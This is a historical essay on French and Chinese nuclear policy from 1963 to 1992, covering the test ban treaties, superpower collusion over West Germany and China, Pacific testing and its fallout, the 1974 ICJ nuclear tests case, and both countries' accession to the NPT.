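Kennedy sent the letter, but it was vague. The draft that Ball read had offered to explore how the French programme might get "the necessary technical information". In the version sent to Paris (*Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*), Kennedy offered only to "explore alternatives" that might make French testing in the air, in space and under water unnecessary. He warned of "political and technical problems" and asked de Gaulle not to make an early final decision. Bohlen had complained that the wording was fuzzy and might cause trouble if the help turned out to be small. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, Kennedy and his advisers discussed this complaint on 23 July and decided not to make the wording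 more precise. They also cut a sentence about not dismaying America's allies, because Kennedy believed any mention of the allies would be "a red rag to the General".

Kennedy's letter reached the Élysée Palace on 25 July, the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. Four days later de Gaulle publicly refused to take part. The timing can't have helped, since Kennedy was asking him to keep an open mind about a text that others had already finished. Kennedy had also promised to explore possibilities without saying what France would get.

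The more basic obstacle was what Washington would want in return. Ball insisted that any help should require de Gaulle to assign his nuclear force to NATO, on terms at least as firm as those Britain had accepted for its American Polaris missiles. De Gaulle had rejected a similar offer that January. Ball warned that if the letter concealed the condition, de Gaulle would discover it and feel that the "perfidious Anglo-Saxons" had tricked him again. Ten days after the refusal, Ball (1963) argued against trying again in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, because de Gaulle would probably accept help only without political conditions. France mainly wanted control over its own weapons, so it is hard to see what bargain could have worked.

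The Americans did ask Moscow for one favour over France, which was not to comment if de Gaulle announced that he would not sign. Harriman was to tell the Soviets that if they did comment, Washington would have to make a similar statement about China. The Americans were proposing that neither superpower draw attention to the other's difficult partner outside the treaty. This was collusion of a sort, but mostly about publicity, and it would have made French testing easier to tolerate.

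### West Germany as the main Soviet target

The best evidence that the superpowers aimed a treaty at a particular country concerns West Germany, an American ally with no nuclear weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who traces the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 partly to Soviet fear of a West German bomb. No peace treaty had settled the division of Germany, and Moscow worried that a nuclear-armed West Germany would try to undo it. American officials understood this, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets might treat a move towards an independent German nuclear force as a cause for war.

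In mid-1961 Kennedy considered a direct trade in which the Soviets would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would give up any nuclear ambitions, but he was unwilling to force West Germany to accept it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty indirectly achieved part of this by making a first German bomb much harder to develop. Trachtenberg describes a "web of understandings" beneath the treaty. West Germany would have less reason to want a bomb if the Soviets left West Berlin alone, and Berlin would be safer as long as West Germany had no bomb. The United States also promised to keep a large force in Germany more or less permanently.

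Much of this bargain was implicit, so historians have to infer it from what each side said and did. They also still argue about whether the West German government seriously wanted nuclear weapons. But Harriman and Ball, who disagreed about much else, both named China and Germany together when explaining Soviet interest in the test ban.

The Soviet aim in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is much plainer. "The treaty is directed against the FRG [West Germany]," a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said. He added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension, but that German nuclear weapons would raise the danger of a third world war. The historian Leopoldo Nuti quotes him in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), in which Thomas Maddux, Julia Macdonald and others discuss recent studies of nuclear history. The diplomat might have been exaggerating, but his government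 acted as if he was right. Moscow did not criticise India for exploding a nuclear device in May 1974. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and the Soviets thought a nuclear India might help to balance China.

Washington shared the aim but also had an ally to protect. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments worked out a private agreement on NATO's nuclear arrangements, which CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats as a case of cooperation between adversaries. The Americans gave up the multilateral force and, as Cameron explains, got three Soviet concessions in return. The Soviets let Washington drop the force without renouncing it publicly. They accepted a permanent West German seat on a new NATO committee for nuclear planning. In late 1966 they also stopped asking for treaty language that would have banned NATO's existing practice of training allied crews to deliver American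 weapons in wartime. The Americans kept the wording of Articles I and II loose enough to permit this practice.

West Germany had good reason to resent that the United States and the Soviet Union had settled how close it could come to nuclear weapons, but the United States had also bargained on its behalf. France complained most loudly about dual control, yet at least its senior nuclear adviser privately welcomed the result. China was a less important target of this treaty than of the test ban, because the final text recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state.

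### The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973, ten years after the test ban. The agreement looked more like joint rule than either of the earlier treaties. The two leaders promised to avoid confrontations that could lead to a nuclear war with each other or with another country.

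Article IV caused most of the trouble. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to "immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other" if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, appeared to risk a nuclear conflict. The same applied if a quarrel between other countries threatened to draw one of them into a nuclear war. In a crisis over France or China, the Americans could therefore consult Moscow first, or the Soviets could consult Washington. Article VI preserved the right of self-defence and each side's obligations to its allies, so the agreement did not stop either power from keeping its wartime promises.

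Brezhnev had wanted much more, something closer to a condominium than the Americans would accept. In 1972 the Soviets proposed that the two powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought this would wreck NATO's strategy, which relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter a conventional Soviet attack. He also thought it would leave Moscow freer to threaten China. With help from British diplomats, he spent about a year turning the proposal into a general promise of restraint.

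The French and Chinese governments disliked even the weaker version. The French feared that the superpowers would agree to keep a European war away from their own territory and leave the Europeans to fight it, and Michel Jobert, the foreign minister, became the French government's best-known critic of joint superpower rule. The Chinese also saw an attempt at joint domination, but since 1963 they had come to regard the Soviet Union as the greater threat, and they were now on good enough terms with Washington to complain to it directly. They shared Kissinger's worry about giving Moscow a free hand against China.

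The critics soon had an example in the October War in the Middle East. Kissinger flew to Moscow and agreed a ceasefire with Brezhnev, which the Security Council adopted within a day or so. This was the kind of deal Jobert had in mind. But when the ceasefire broke down, Brezhnev threatened to send troops on his own, and the Americans raised the alert level of their forces worldwide. The US–Soviet agreement, then four months old, had not created a partnership that could survive a serious clash of interests, although the two sides did step back from this one.

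### What historians make of collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) make the fullest argument that the superpowers colluded. They call it collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made certain other states bear the burden. Their theory combines two older views of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a cartel of nuclear powers and as a grand bargain that most countries accepted freely.

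They reason that most states would prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will give up the bomb if their neighbours do too, but somebody has to coerce the few that try to get it anyway. Coercion is burdensome, and a superpower would lose out if it disciplined its own clients while its rival armed others. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore had to act together, which was feasible because there were few states to coerce. On this account, most members accepted the treaty as a bargain that served their interests, and the superpowers colluded to impose it on the rest.

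Coe and Vaynman also offer an explanation for the timing. In the 1950s, they argue, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons, but France and China then showed both of them how troublesome an ally with its own bomb could be. This fits well with Ball's memorandum, in which he objected to the French force because it would let de Gaulle defy Washington.

Nuti thinks that French and Chinese behaviour may have had some influence on superpower cooperation but was not the main cause, because "for the Soviets, the main concern was Germany all along, not China". In his view, the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other, which made it urgent to settle matters in Europe. The Soviet evidence supports his view. Khrushchev shrugged off the French bomb and joked about the Chinese one, while Soviet diplomats spent years trying to keep West Germany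 away from nuclear weapons. Kennedy's fear of China does not fit the theory about allies very well either, since China was not his ally.

The historian Francis Gavin emphasizes Washington's role more. He argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, to friends as well as enemies, was a basic aim of American strategy after 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening up world trade. This explains why American officials were willing to work with their main enemy against their own allies' nuclear ambitions. Kennedy's letter to de Gaulle fits this argument less well, because Kennedy was ready to consider helping a French programme in exchange for a signature. Gavin could fairly answer that Ball wanted to tie any help to NATO control. Nuti also thinks Gavin makes American policy look too consistent, since Washington was sharing nuclear weapons with its allies in the late 1950s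 to strengthen NATO.

Burr and Richelson cover only China and mainly respond to Bundy, who later claimed that discussion of preventive action had been just talk. They show that the American side went well beyond talk and that Moscow turned down every approach. In his history of the period, Hunt thinks the nuclear powers backed the treaties largely to protect their own pre-eminence, but he gives a larger role than the others do to the many smaller states that also wanted rules.

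These scholars disagree mostly about motives, and the records support the claim of a shared interest better in some cases than in others. The evidence is strong that both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. Neither wanted China to have the bomb, but only the United States was willing to do much about it. There is little sign that Moscow cared about the French bomb, and American officials were divided over whether to obstruct it or assist it in return for some control.

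It is much less controversial that the two governments drafted the treaties jointly. Washington and Moscow wrote the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and they settled its most sensitive question in their private bargain over NATO before other governments saw the text. The test ban is a slightly weaker example, because Britain helped negotiate it and Khrushchev accepted a form of ban that the Western powers had already proposed in August 1962.

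The evidence for joint enforcement from the 1960s is poor. Kennedy asked for it against China and Khrushchev refused, and no one tried it against France. West Germany stayed non-nuclear largely because it depended on American protection, and Washington did not need Soviet help to threaten to withdraw it.

The two governments cooperated more closely after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Declassified cables show American and Soviet officials sharing sensitive intelligence, working out new controls on nuclear exports and turning to each other for support, according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*. They did this often enough that states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion". But each government set this cooperation aside when it had something more important to protect. Moscow let India's 1974 nuclear test pass. Washington needed Israel,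 Pakistan and South Africa for other purposes, so when it failed to stop them from developing nuclear weapons, it asked them not to test or announce the weapons.

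## Testing outside the treaty, and how both stopped

France and China did not join the LTBT, so both could test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and they did so 69 times between 1964 and 1980.

| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| Air tests after August 1963 | 46, at Moruroa and Fangataufa atolls in French Polynesia | 23, at Lop Nur in Xinjiang |
| Underground tests after August 1963 | 156: 9 in Algeria and 147 in Polynesia | 22, at Lop Nur |
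| First hydrogen bomb | 24 August 1968 | 17 June 1967 |
| Last air test | 14 September 1974 | 16 October 1980 |
| Last test of any kind | 27 January 1996 | 29 July 1996 |

The Polynesian counts come from Ruff (2022), who wrote for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The Chinese counts come from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. *China's Nuclear Tests*, which groups the tests by yield, lists 47 instead of the usual 45.

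### What open-air tests made possible

France had tested underground four times in the Algerian Sahara before the LTBT opened for signature, and it did so nine more times by February 1966. The peace agreement of 1962 let it use the desert sites for only five years, so it moved to Polynesia. It exploded its first device there on 2 July 1966, according to the timeline *Radioactive France*. France could have kept testing underground by digging shafts in the atolls, as it later did, but that would have delayed the hydrogen bomb it wanted.

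A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary nuclear explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and it can release as much energy as millions of tons of TNT. Containing such an explosion underground requires burying the bomb very deep, but the French could test one in the open air by hanging it from a balloon. In August 1968 they exploded a device weighing three tons this way, 520 metres above Fangataufa, with a force of 2.6 megatons, according to Sonicbomb, an enthusiasts' website. Their last underground test, in 1996, was less than a twentieth as powerful. China's biggest air tests reached about four megatons, and it has not tested anything above 660 kilotons since 1980.

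Open-air tests also let both countries try out a whole weapon, delivery included, which they could not have done in an underground shaft. In July 1966 a French Mirage IV bomber dropped a live nuclear bomb near Moruroa. That October, China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead across its own territory to Lop Nur.

A signatory could still have built a hydrogen bomb by testing underground. In 1971 the United States exploded a device of almost five megatons under the Alaskan island of Amchitka, at the bottom of a shaft about 1.8 kilometres deep. But it had far more money than France or China and had already tested underground hundreds of times, while China had done so only once by mid-1973. Refusing the treaty therefore saved France and China years and a good deal of money. It probably mattered more to China, which went from its first device to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months. France took eight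 and a half years, so a programme clearly needed more than the freedom to test in the air.

### Who lived with the fallout

The French exploded their first Polynesian devices on barges in the lagoon. Explosions so close to the water produced heavy fallout, so the French switched to balloons, according to *Fangataufa and Moruroa, French Polynesia*. But in July 1967 high winds destroyed the balloon for a test called Arcturus. The French had no spare, so they fired the device from a barge, three metres above the water. Sonicbomb records significant fallout from the test.

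According to The Cove's *Facts and figures*, published on an Australian Army website, France chose the atolls partly because their isolation made foreign scrutiny less likely, and Polynesia was an overseas territory "powerless to resist". De Gaulle had complained in 1963 about governments that settled matters without France, and the Polynesians could have made the same complaint about the French government.

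Protesters sailed into the test area, and French intelligence agents sabotaged some of their boats. In the worst attack, in July 1985, a decade after France had moved its tests underground, agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour with two mines, killing the photographer Fernando Pereira. Ruff reports that President Mitterrand had apparently approved the operation, and that the two agents New Zealand caught were soon back in France, where they were promoted. He also notes that France has released its fallout measurements piecemeal over decades.

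In 2026 French legislators were still arguing about compensation for victims of the tests in Algeria and Polynesia. On 1 December the parliament passed a law that makes it easier for them to claim. It could cost 2.3 billion euros over 10 to 20 years, according to Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026). Under the old rules, officials could reject people whose estimated exposure fell below a threshold. The new law abolishes the threshold and reopens rejected claims, but tightens some residence requirements for Polynesia, as Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026) explains. The government tried and failed to rewrite the bill on the day of the vote, according to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026).

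Much less is known about Xinjiang. The best evidence is of fallout on the ground, which Makhijani (2022) takes from a 1999 scientific review. The fallout included iodine-131, which is radioactive and collects in the thyroid gland. After an air test in June 1974, iodine-131 in the city of Lanzhou reached 10,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per square metre. Xining had the same level after the last air test, in October 1980. People in some of the affected provinces ate little iodine, so their bodies would have absorbed more of the radioactive kind.

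We can't tell from these measurements how many people fell ill. *Lop Nor, China* describes radiation-induced disease and malformations as a major health problem among the Uyghurs, the largest of the region's minorities, but this claim is much harder to establish than the amount of iodine on a city's streets.

### Australia and New Zealand go to court

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Australia asked the judges to declare that further atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific would break international law, and to order France to stop. A week later the French ambassador to the Netherlands replied that the Court was "manifestly not competent". The Court's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) records that France did not send a lawyer or file a defence.

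In June the Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France started a new series of tests a month later. In January 1974 it withdrew from the 1928 treaty that Australia was using to bring it before the Court.

France then began to announce that it would stop testing in the air. On 8 June 1974 the president's office said that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. Two days later France told New Zealand in a note that the summer's air tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no air tests in 1975, and agreed with a journalist that he had left out the phrase "in the normal course of events".

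Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Senate in September that France's ability to test underground was not the same as a promise never to test in the air again, and that Australia still had no legal protection. On 20 December the International Court of Justice disagreed by nine votes to six. It ruled that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or offers anything in return. The judges found that France had made such a promise to the whole world, so Australia had what it wanted and the court had nothing left to decide.

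This result was odd because Australia wanted a firm promise, yet the Court found a firmer one in the French statements than Australia had. This reading also let the judges avoid the harder question of whether atmospheric tests were illegal for a country that had not signed the LTBT. Four of the dissenters objected jointly that Australia had asked for a ruling on that question.

The ruling still bound France, in one way more tightly than the treaty would have. A party can leave the LTBT on three months' notice, but the Court held that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind. The obligation was also narrower than the treaty's, because it covered only the air over the South Pacific. In 1995 New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case over underground tests, but the judges refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

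### Why the air tests stopped

China stopped later and more quietly. It last tested in the air on 16 October 1980, 16 years after its first test. EBSCO's *China Conducts Atmospheric Nuclear Test* notes that China's previous air test was in December 1978, so the programme was already slowing. The government did not promise to stop until March 1986, when Premier Zhao Ziyang said that China had not tested in the air for years and would not do so again. Under the Court's 1974 reasoning, this public promise may well bind China too, though no court has ruled on it.

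The simplest explanation is that both countries had finished the tests they could do cheaply only in the air. French ministers more or less admitted this. The president's office justified moving underground by citing "the stage reached" in the weapons programme, and the foreign minister told the United Nations that French technology now made underground testing possible. The Chinese yields suggest the same. China's biggest test in 1976–80 yielded four megatons, but none in the next five years exceeded 15 kilotons.

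But both countries still needed tests. After they stopped testing in the atmosphere, France carried out another 147 tests in Polynesia and China carried out about 20 at home. Hanging the devices from balloons or dropping them from aircraft would have been cheaper, but France paid for shafts for two decades. Shafts have some military advantages, since foreign laboratories can learn about a bomb's design from debris in the air. But France had done without those advantages from 1966 to 1974, and the protests probably had something to do with its decision to switch. In May 1973 a French minister told parliament that the programme would go ahead as planned whatever Australia and others said. Thirteen months later his government announced the end of air tests.

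The LTBT contributed to this pressure by ending the other nuclear powers' atmospheric tests. Australia had let Britain test nuclear weapons above ground on Australian soil in the 1950s, and it would have found it much harder to sue France in 1973 if the Americans and the British had still been testing over the Pacific. By then, France and China were known to be the only countries putting new fallout into the atmosphere.

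The treaty therefore did not stop either country from testing in the air when those tests mattered most to its programme, and both built hydrogen bombs. It probably helped to end French air tests somewhat earlier than the programme alone would have done, and it made resuming them very hard to defend. The case that it influenced China is weaker, because nobody took China to court and it kept testing in the air for six years after France had stopped. French officials had complained in 1963 that the superpowers were giving up air tests only once they could do without them, and France and China later did the same.

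### The last series and a complete ban

France suspended all testing in 1992, the year it and China joined the NPT. In May 1995, when the members made the treaty permanent, France promised "utmost restraint" in testing, according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. TIMETABLE OF EVENTS*. A month later the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests. Consumers abroad boycotted French goods, and France stopped after the sixth test, on 27 January 1996, according to the CTBTO's *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test*.

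China had not joined the pause. It carried out 11 tests between 1991 and 1996, according to *China's Nuclear Tests*, compared with nine in the whole previous decade. Governments had been negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in Geneva since January 1994. France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed a few last tests, according to Hall (2026) in *30 years later*.

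China tested for the last time on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium starting the next day. In a statement circulated by its UN ambassador (Qin (1996), *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*), the government presented the halt as an answer to the appeals of the non-nuclear states. It also wrote that China now had "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force", which sounds more like the deciding reason. It repeated several demands from Zhou Enlai's 1963 plan, including the withdrawal of nuclear weapons from foreign soil and a treaty to abolish them all.

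The Geneva talks ended without a consensus, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. France and China signed on 24 September, the first day they could. China signed second, after the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. France ratified the treaty in April 1998, together with Britain, and dismantled its Pacific test centre, but China has never ratified it.

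The new treaty met most of France and China's objections to the LTBT. It also banned underground tests, and France and China had helped to write it. It treated the five nuclear powers alike. All five are among the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, so China can block it just as the United States can. India voted against it and refused to sign, partly because it set no date for disarmament and came after the nuclear powers had run all the tests they needed. Zhou and de Gaulle had made similar objections to the 1963 test ban, but by now France and China had finished testing too.

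By then France and China had little reason to join the LTBT. They would have entered as ordinary members, without the original parties' veto. They would also have had to admit, at least implicitly, that the treaty they had called a fraud or an irrelevance was worth having. While France was still testing under Moruroa, joining would also have been legally risky, because the treaty forbids tests that spread debris beyond the testing country's territory, and debris escaping from an atoll could easily have done that. After 1996 the CTBT covered everything in the older treaty and more.

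### The dispute over Lop Nur

The CTBT is still not in force. Of the 44 countries that must ratify it first, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing* (2026). Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. But countries that have signed are already obliged not to undermine the treaty, and in 2016 the five nuclear powers jointly said that a test explosion would undermine it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

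In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume "on an equal basis" with China and Russia. In February 2026 the State Department gave a reason, accusing China of secretly testing a device at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020 and muffling the explosion in a large underground chamber. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

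Independent monitors can't settle the accusation. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its sensors picked up two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. It can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these were far smaller. The Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR also found a signal from the area. They thought an explosion could have produced it, but so could an earthquake, and they would neither confirm nor refute the accusation. American officials put the explosion at 10 tons. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, tests below 100 tons can help with safety checks and simple low-yield designs. China would have gained far less from a test that small than from its air tests of the 1960s.

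France has backed the treaty. On 1 May 2026 it joined Britain and the United States in proposing talks among the five nuclear powers on how to detect tests of any size. American officials have been talking quietly to China about the charge. CNN reported in October that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's sites, but Chinese officials denied having proposed any, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The same month, an American official gave a presentation at the UN that diplomats called "confrontational". The American mission had advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

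The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once it is in force. That requires both China and the United States to ratify it, and the US government says it is not currently pursuing ratification.

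## Why both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992

China joined the NPT on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August. The treaty's text had not changed since it opened for signature in 1968, and both countries were still among the five nuclear-weapon states under its terms.

Joining had always seemed to require little of either country. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear chemist who chaired the IAEA's board of governors, wrote in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* in 1980 that the treaty did not hamper France's activities and even confirmed its status as a nuclear power. In his account, France had already condemned the LTBT as discriminatory, so it could hardly join another treaty with the same fault. If he was right, France stayed out mainly to be consistent, but that does not explain why consistency mattered less by 1991.

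### France's promise and its exports

France had promised in 1968 to behave exactly like a member of the treaty. For a nuclear-weapon state, this meant not helping anyone else build a bomb and exporting nuclear material and equipment only under IAEA safeguards. The promise barely constrained France until the 1970s, when it became a major nuclear exporter.

France's most worrying nuclear export was the reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a bomb. In the mid-1970s French companies agreed to build reprocessing plants for South Korea and Pakistan, and France sold Iraq a large research reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium. South Korea cancelled its order in 1976 under American pressure. France backed out of the Pakistani plant in 1978, and Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, before it had started up.

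These sales probably kept to the letter of the treaty. Iraq and South Korea were both members, and all three deals included safeguards. West Germany, which joined in May 1975, promised Brazil a reprocessing plant the following month. But Pakistan was outside the treaty and had a strong reason to want a bomb after India's test of 1974, so selling it the means to make plutonium conflicted with the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

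The French government seems to have come to accept this view. In May 1975 it set up a committee of ministries to examine sensitive exports. In September 1976, after proposed sales to Pakistan and South Africa had attracted attention abroad, it added a council under the president, according to Senator Guy Cabanel's 1992 report to the Senate on joining the treaty, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*. That October the council declared that France would not encourage the spread of nuclear weapons through commercial competition. France had also joined the London Club, a group of exporting countries that began meeting in 1975 to agree on common rules.

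While still refusing to sign the treaty, France made it easier for other countries to ratify it. West Germany, Italy and Japan had delayed ratification, partly because they feared losing business to countries with fewer restrictions. Goldschmidt writes that France removed one of the last obstacles in 1975, when it committed itself to an export policy in line with the treaty.

French officials still refused to go as far as the United States, which wanted nuclear exporters to require full-scope safeguards. Under this rule, exporters would sell only to countries that put all their nuclear plants under inspection, including those they had built themselves. France objected that the rule would drive developing countries to trade with one another, or with China, where nobody could monitor them. This argument had some merit in the early 1980s, when China was selling without any safeguards. It also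 served France's commercial interests, since France had reactors to sell.

The NPT did not clearly require exporters to demand full-scope safeguards from buyers, so France did not break its promise by refusing to demand them. Until about 1976, France followed the treaty's terms but risked undermining its purpose. After that, it behaved much as a member would have.

### Mitterrand changes course

On 8 May 1991 a French official told a British diplomat that Paris was considering whether to join the NPT immediately or put off the decision until 1994, the year before the treaty's members were due to decide how long to extend the treaty. The British record, summarised in NonProArchive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), lists isolation within the European Community among France's concerns. The Community was then negotiating a common foreign and security policy, and its eleven other members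 had all joined the NPT, most recently Spain in 1987.

The two men spent much of the conversation on trade. France was ready to adopt full-scope safeguards but had existing commitments to India and Pakistan. It had renewable nuclear fuel contracts with India, but only an agreement in principle with Pakistan. They also discussed whether France should announce the new export rule at the London summit of the G7, the group of leading industrial democracies. The French preferred to announce it earlier and elsewhere.

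Less than four weeks later, on 3 June, President Mitterrand announced that France would join the treaty as part of a plan that also covered chemical and biological weapons, missiles and conventional arms sales. President Bush had proposed arms control for the Middle East a few days earlier, and French officials called his plan "insufficiently ambitious", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact*. The newspaper also quoted Claire Tréan of Le Monde, who wrote that joining would "put no new constraint on France" but should make its language on disarmament more credible.

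In a written reply to a deputy, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*, the French government described joining the treaty as the logical continuation of its recent work against proliferation and said France had long supported the treaty's basic principles and aims. That claim of long support is hard to reconcile with twenty years of French complaints about the treaty's basic principle, and if it was true, France could have joined much earlier.

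France also did not promise to disarm any sooner. A week later, a British minister told the House of Commons that France would take part in nuclear disarmament only once the conditions it had set in 1983 were met, according to Hansard (1991). France had required that the superpowers' arsenals come much closer in size to those of other countries, that the race in anti-missile and similar weapons end, and that the imbalance in conventional forces in Europe shrink.

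The export rule was the larger concession. France accepted full-scope safeguards that summer and declared the new policy on 24 September 1991. It could no longer sign new contracts for sensitive nuclear goods with India, Pakistan, Israel, Algeria or Cuba, although it kept an exception for the safety of existing plants. At the London summit in July, Mitterrand had opposed a G7 working group on arms sales and proliferation. He said that the G7 was not meant to be "the world's directorate" and wanted the United Nations to do the work instead. De Gaulle might have said the same, but France was now a member of the small group that Mitterrand wanted to limit, and it had a veto at the United Nations.

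In April 1992 Cabanel recommended that the Senate approve joining the NPT, which he called an "essentially political" gesture. He was much more worried by Mitterrand's suspension of nuclear tests a week earlier, which he thought might weaken the French deterrent. He also suggested that France might consider joining the LTBT, since it now tested only underground, but the government did not take up this idea. France completed its accession to the NPT by depositing the papers in London on 3 August, according to UNODA.

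### China's longer journey

China had to change its position more than France did, because in the early 1960s its leaders argued that more countries should have the bomb. Zhou Enlai said in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if every country had nuclear weapons. In August 1963 the Chinese government was more selective, stating that the weapons helped peace in socialist hands and harmed it in imperialist ones. The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* describes China's declared policy in that decade as support for proliferation to break "the hegemony of the superpowers".

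Once China had its own bomb, it was reluctant to help other countries get one. Foreign minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs. China reportedly turned down Egypt in the late 1960s and Libya in 1970. By the early 1970s, Zhou Enlai was also saying he worried that Japan might build nuclear weapons, which gave China a good reason to reconsider whether every country should have them. Still, Chinese officials kept calling the NPT a conspiracy until at least 1978.

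In the early 1980s China's nuclear industry began exporting, mainly to earn foreign currency. It sold enriched uranium and heavy water, which certain reactors use, to Argentina and South Africa without safeguards. It even supplied its rival India with at least 130 tonnes of heavy water between 1982 and 1987, probably through middlemen. The government hardly controlled these sales, and probably no one in Beijing intended to help India make plutonium.

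American officials concluded that China had directly helped Pakistan's weapons programme, and that in the early 1980s it had probably supplied a bomb design and some highly enriched uranium. A secret State Department assessment of June 1983 was more cautious, describing help with bomb design as only possible. China had a clear motive, since a nuclear Pakistan would tie down India. It could also learn from Pakistan's centrifuges for enriching uranium, which were more advanced than its own equipment. But Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House in January 1984 that China did not "help other countries to develop nuclear weapons". The National Interest judges that some of China's help to Pakistan in the 1980s would have clearly violated the NPT if China had been a member. Membership would therefore have ruled out some of this help, though it would have allowed most of France's sales.

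Zhao made his statement while China was negotiating for American nuclear technology. Washington insisted on better controls first, and China gave way in stages. It joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and promised to put all its nuclear exports under safeguards. It still refused to join the NPT, which it called discriminatory. Deng Xiaoping was pushing through controversial economic reforms, and joining would have been another open break with Mao's policies.

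Chinese officials began to discuss membership in late 1987 or early 1988. Some had noticed that China was rejecting the treaty even though it had already accepted most of its obligations and would lose nothing by joining. In an article published in the spring of 1990, Zou Yunhua, an army colonel who specialised in arms control, called the treaty flawed but credited it with restraining the spread of nuclear weapons. China and France both sent observers to the NPT's review conference that August.

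In April 1991 American newspapers reported that China was building a research reactor in the Algerian desert, without safeguards. Beijing answered that it had signed the contract in 1983, before joining the IAEA, and Algeria soon agreed to inspections. The episode hurt China in Washington, where Congress was debating whether to renew China's normal trading terms. In June Chinese officials told an American envoy that they were seriously considering joining the NPT. They announced their decision to join in August, during a visit by the Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu.

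China attached a statement to its accession the following March. In Katrin Heilmann's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha, who later became China's ambassador for disarmament, called it "a statement of reservations". He said China still objected that the treaty favoured the nuclear powers and did not mention a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China repeated its call for all five nuclear powers to make that promise in a 1995 statement, preserved in FAS's *1995 Review and Extension Conference*. China had once called the treaty unequal, and it joined without withdrawing its criticism. Even so, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) calls the treaty the "cornerstone" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

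### What changed their minds, and when

The order of events rules out some explanations and weakens others.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1987 | The superpowers sign the INF Treaty; around this time Chinese officials begin to discuss joining the NPT |
| June 1989 | The Chinese army kills protesters around Tiananmen Square, and Western countries and Japan impose sanctions |
| August 1990 | France and China send observers to the NPT review conference |
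| October 1990 | Germany reunites |
| February 1991 | The Gulf War ends |
| 3 June 1991 | Mitterrand announces that France will join |
| Late June and July 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium |
| 31 July 1991 | The superpowers sign START |
| August 1991 | China announces that it will join |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |
| 9 March 1992 | China joins |
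| 3 August 1992 | France joins |

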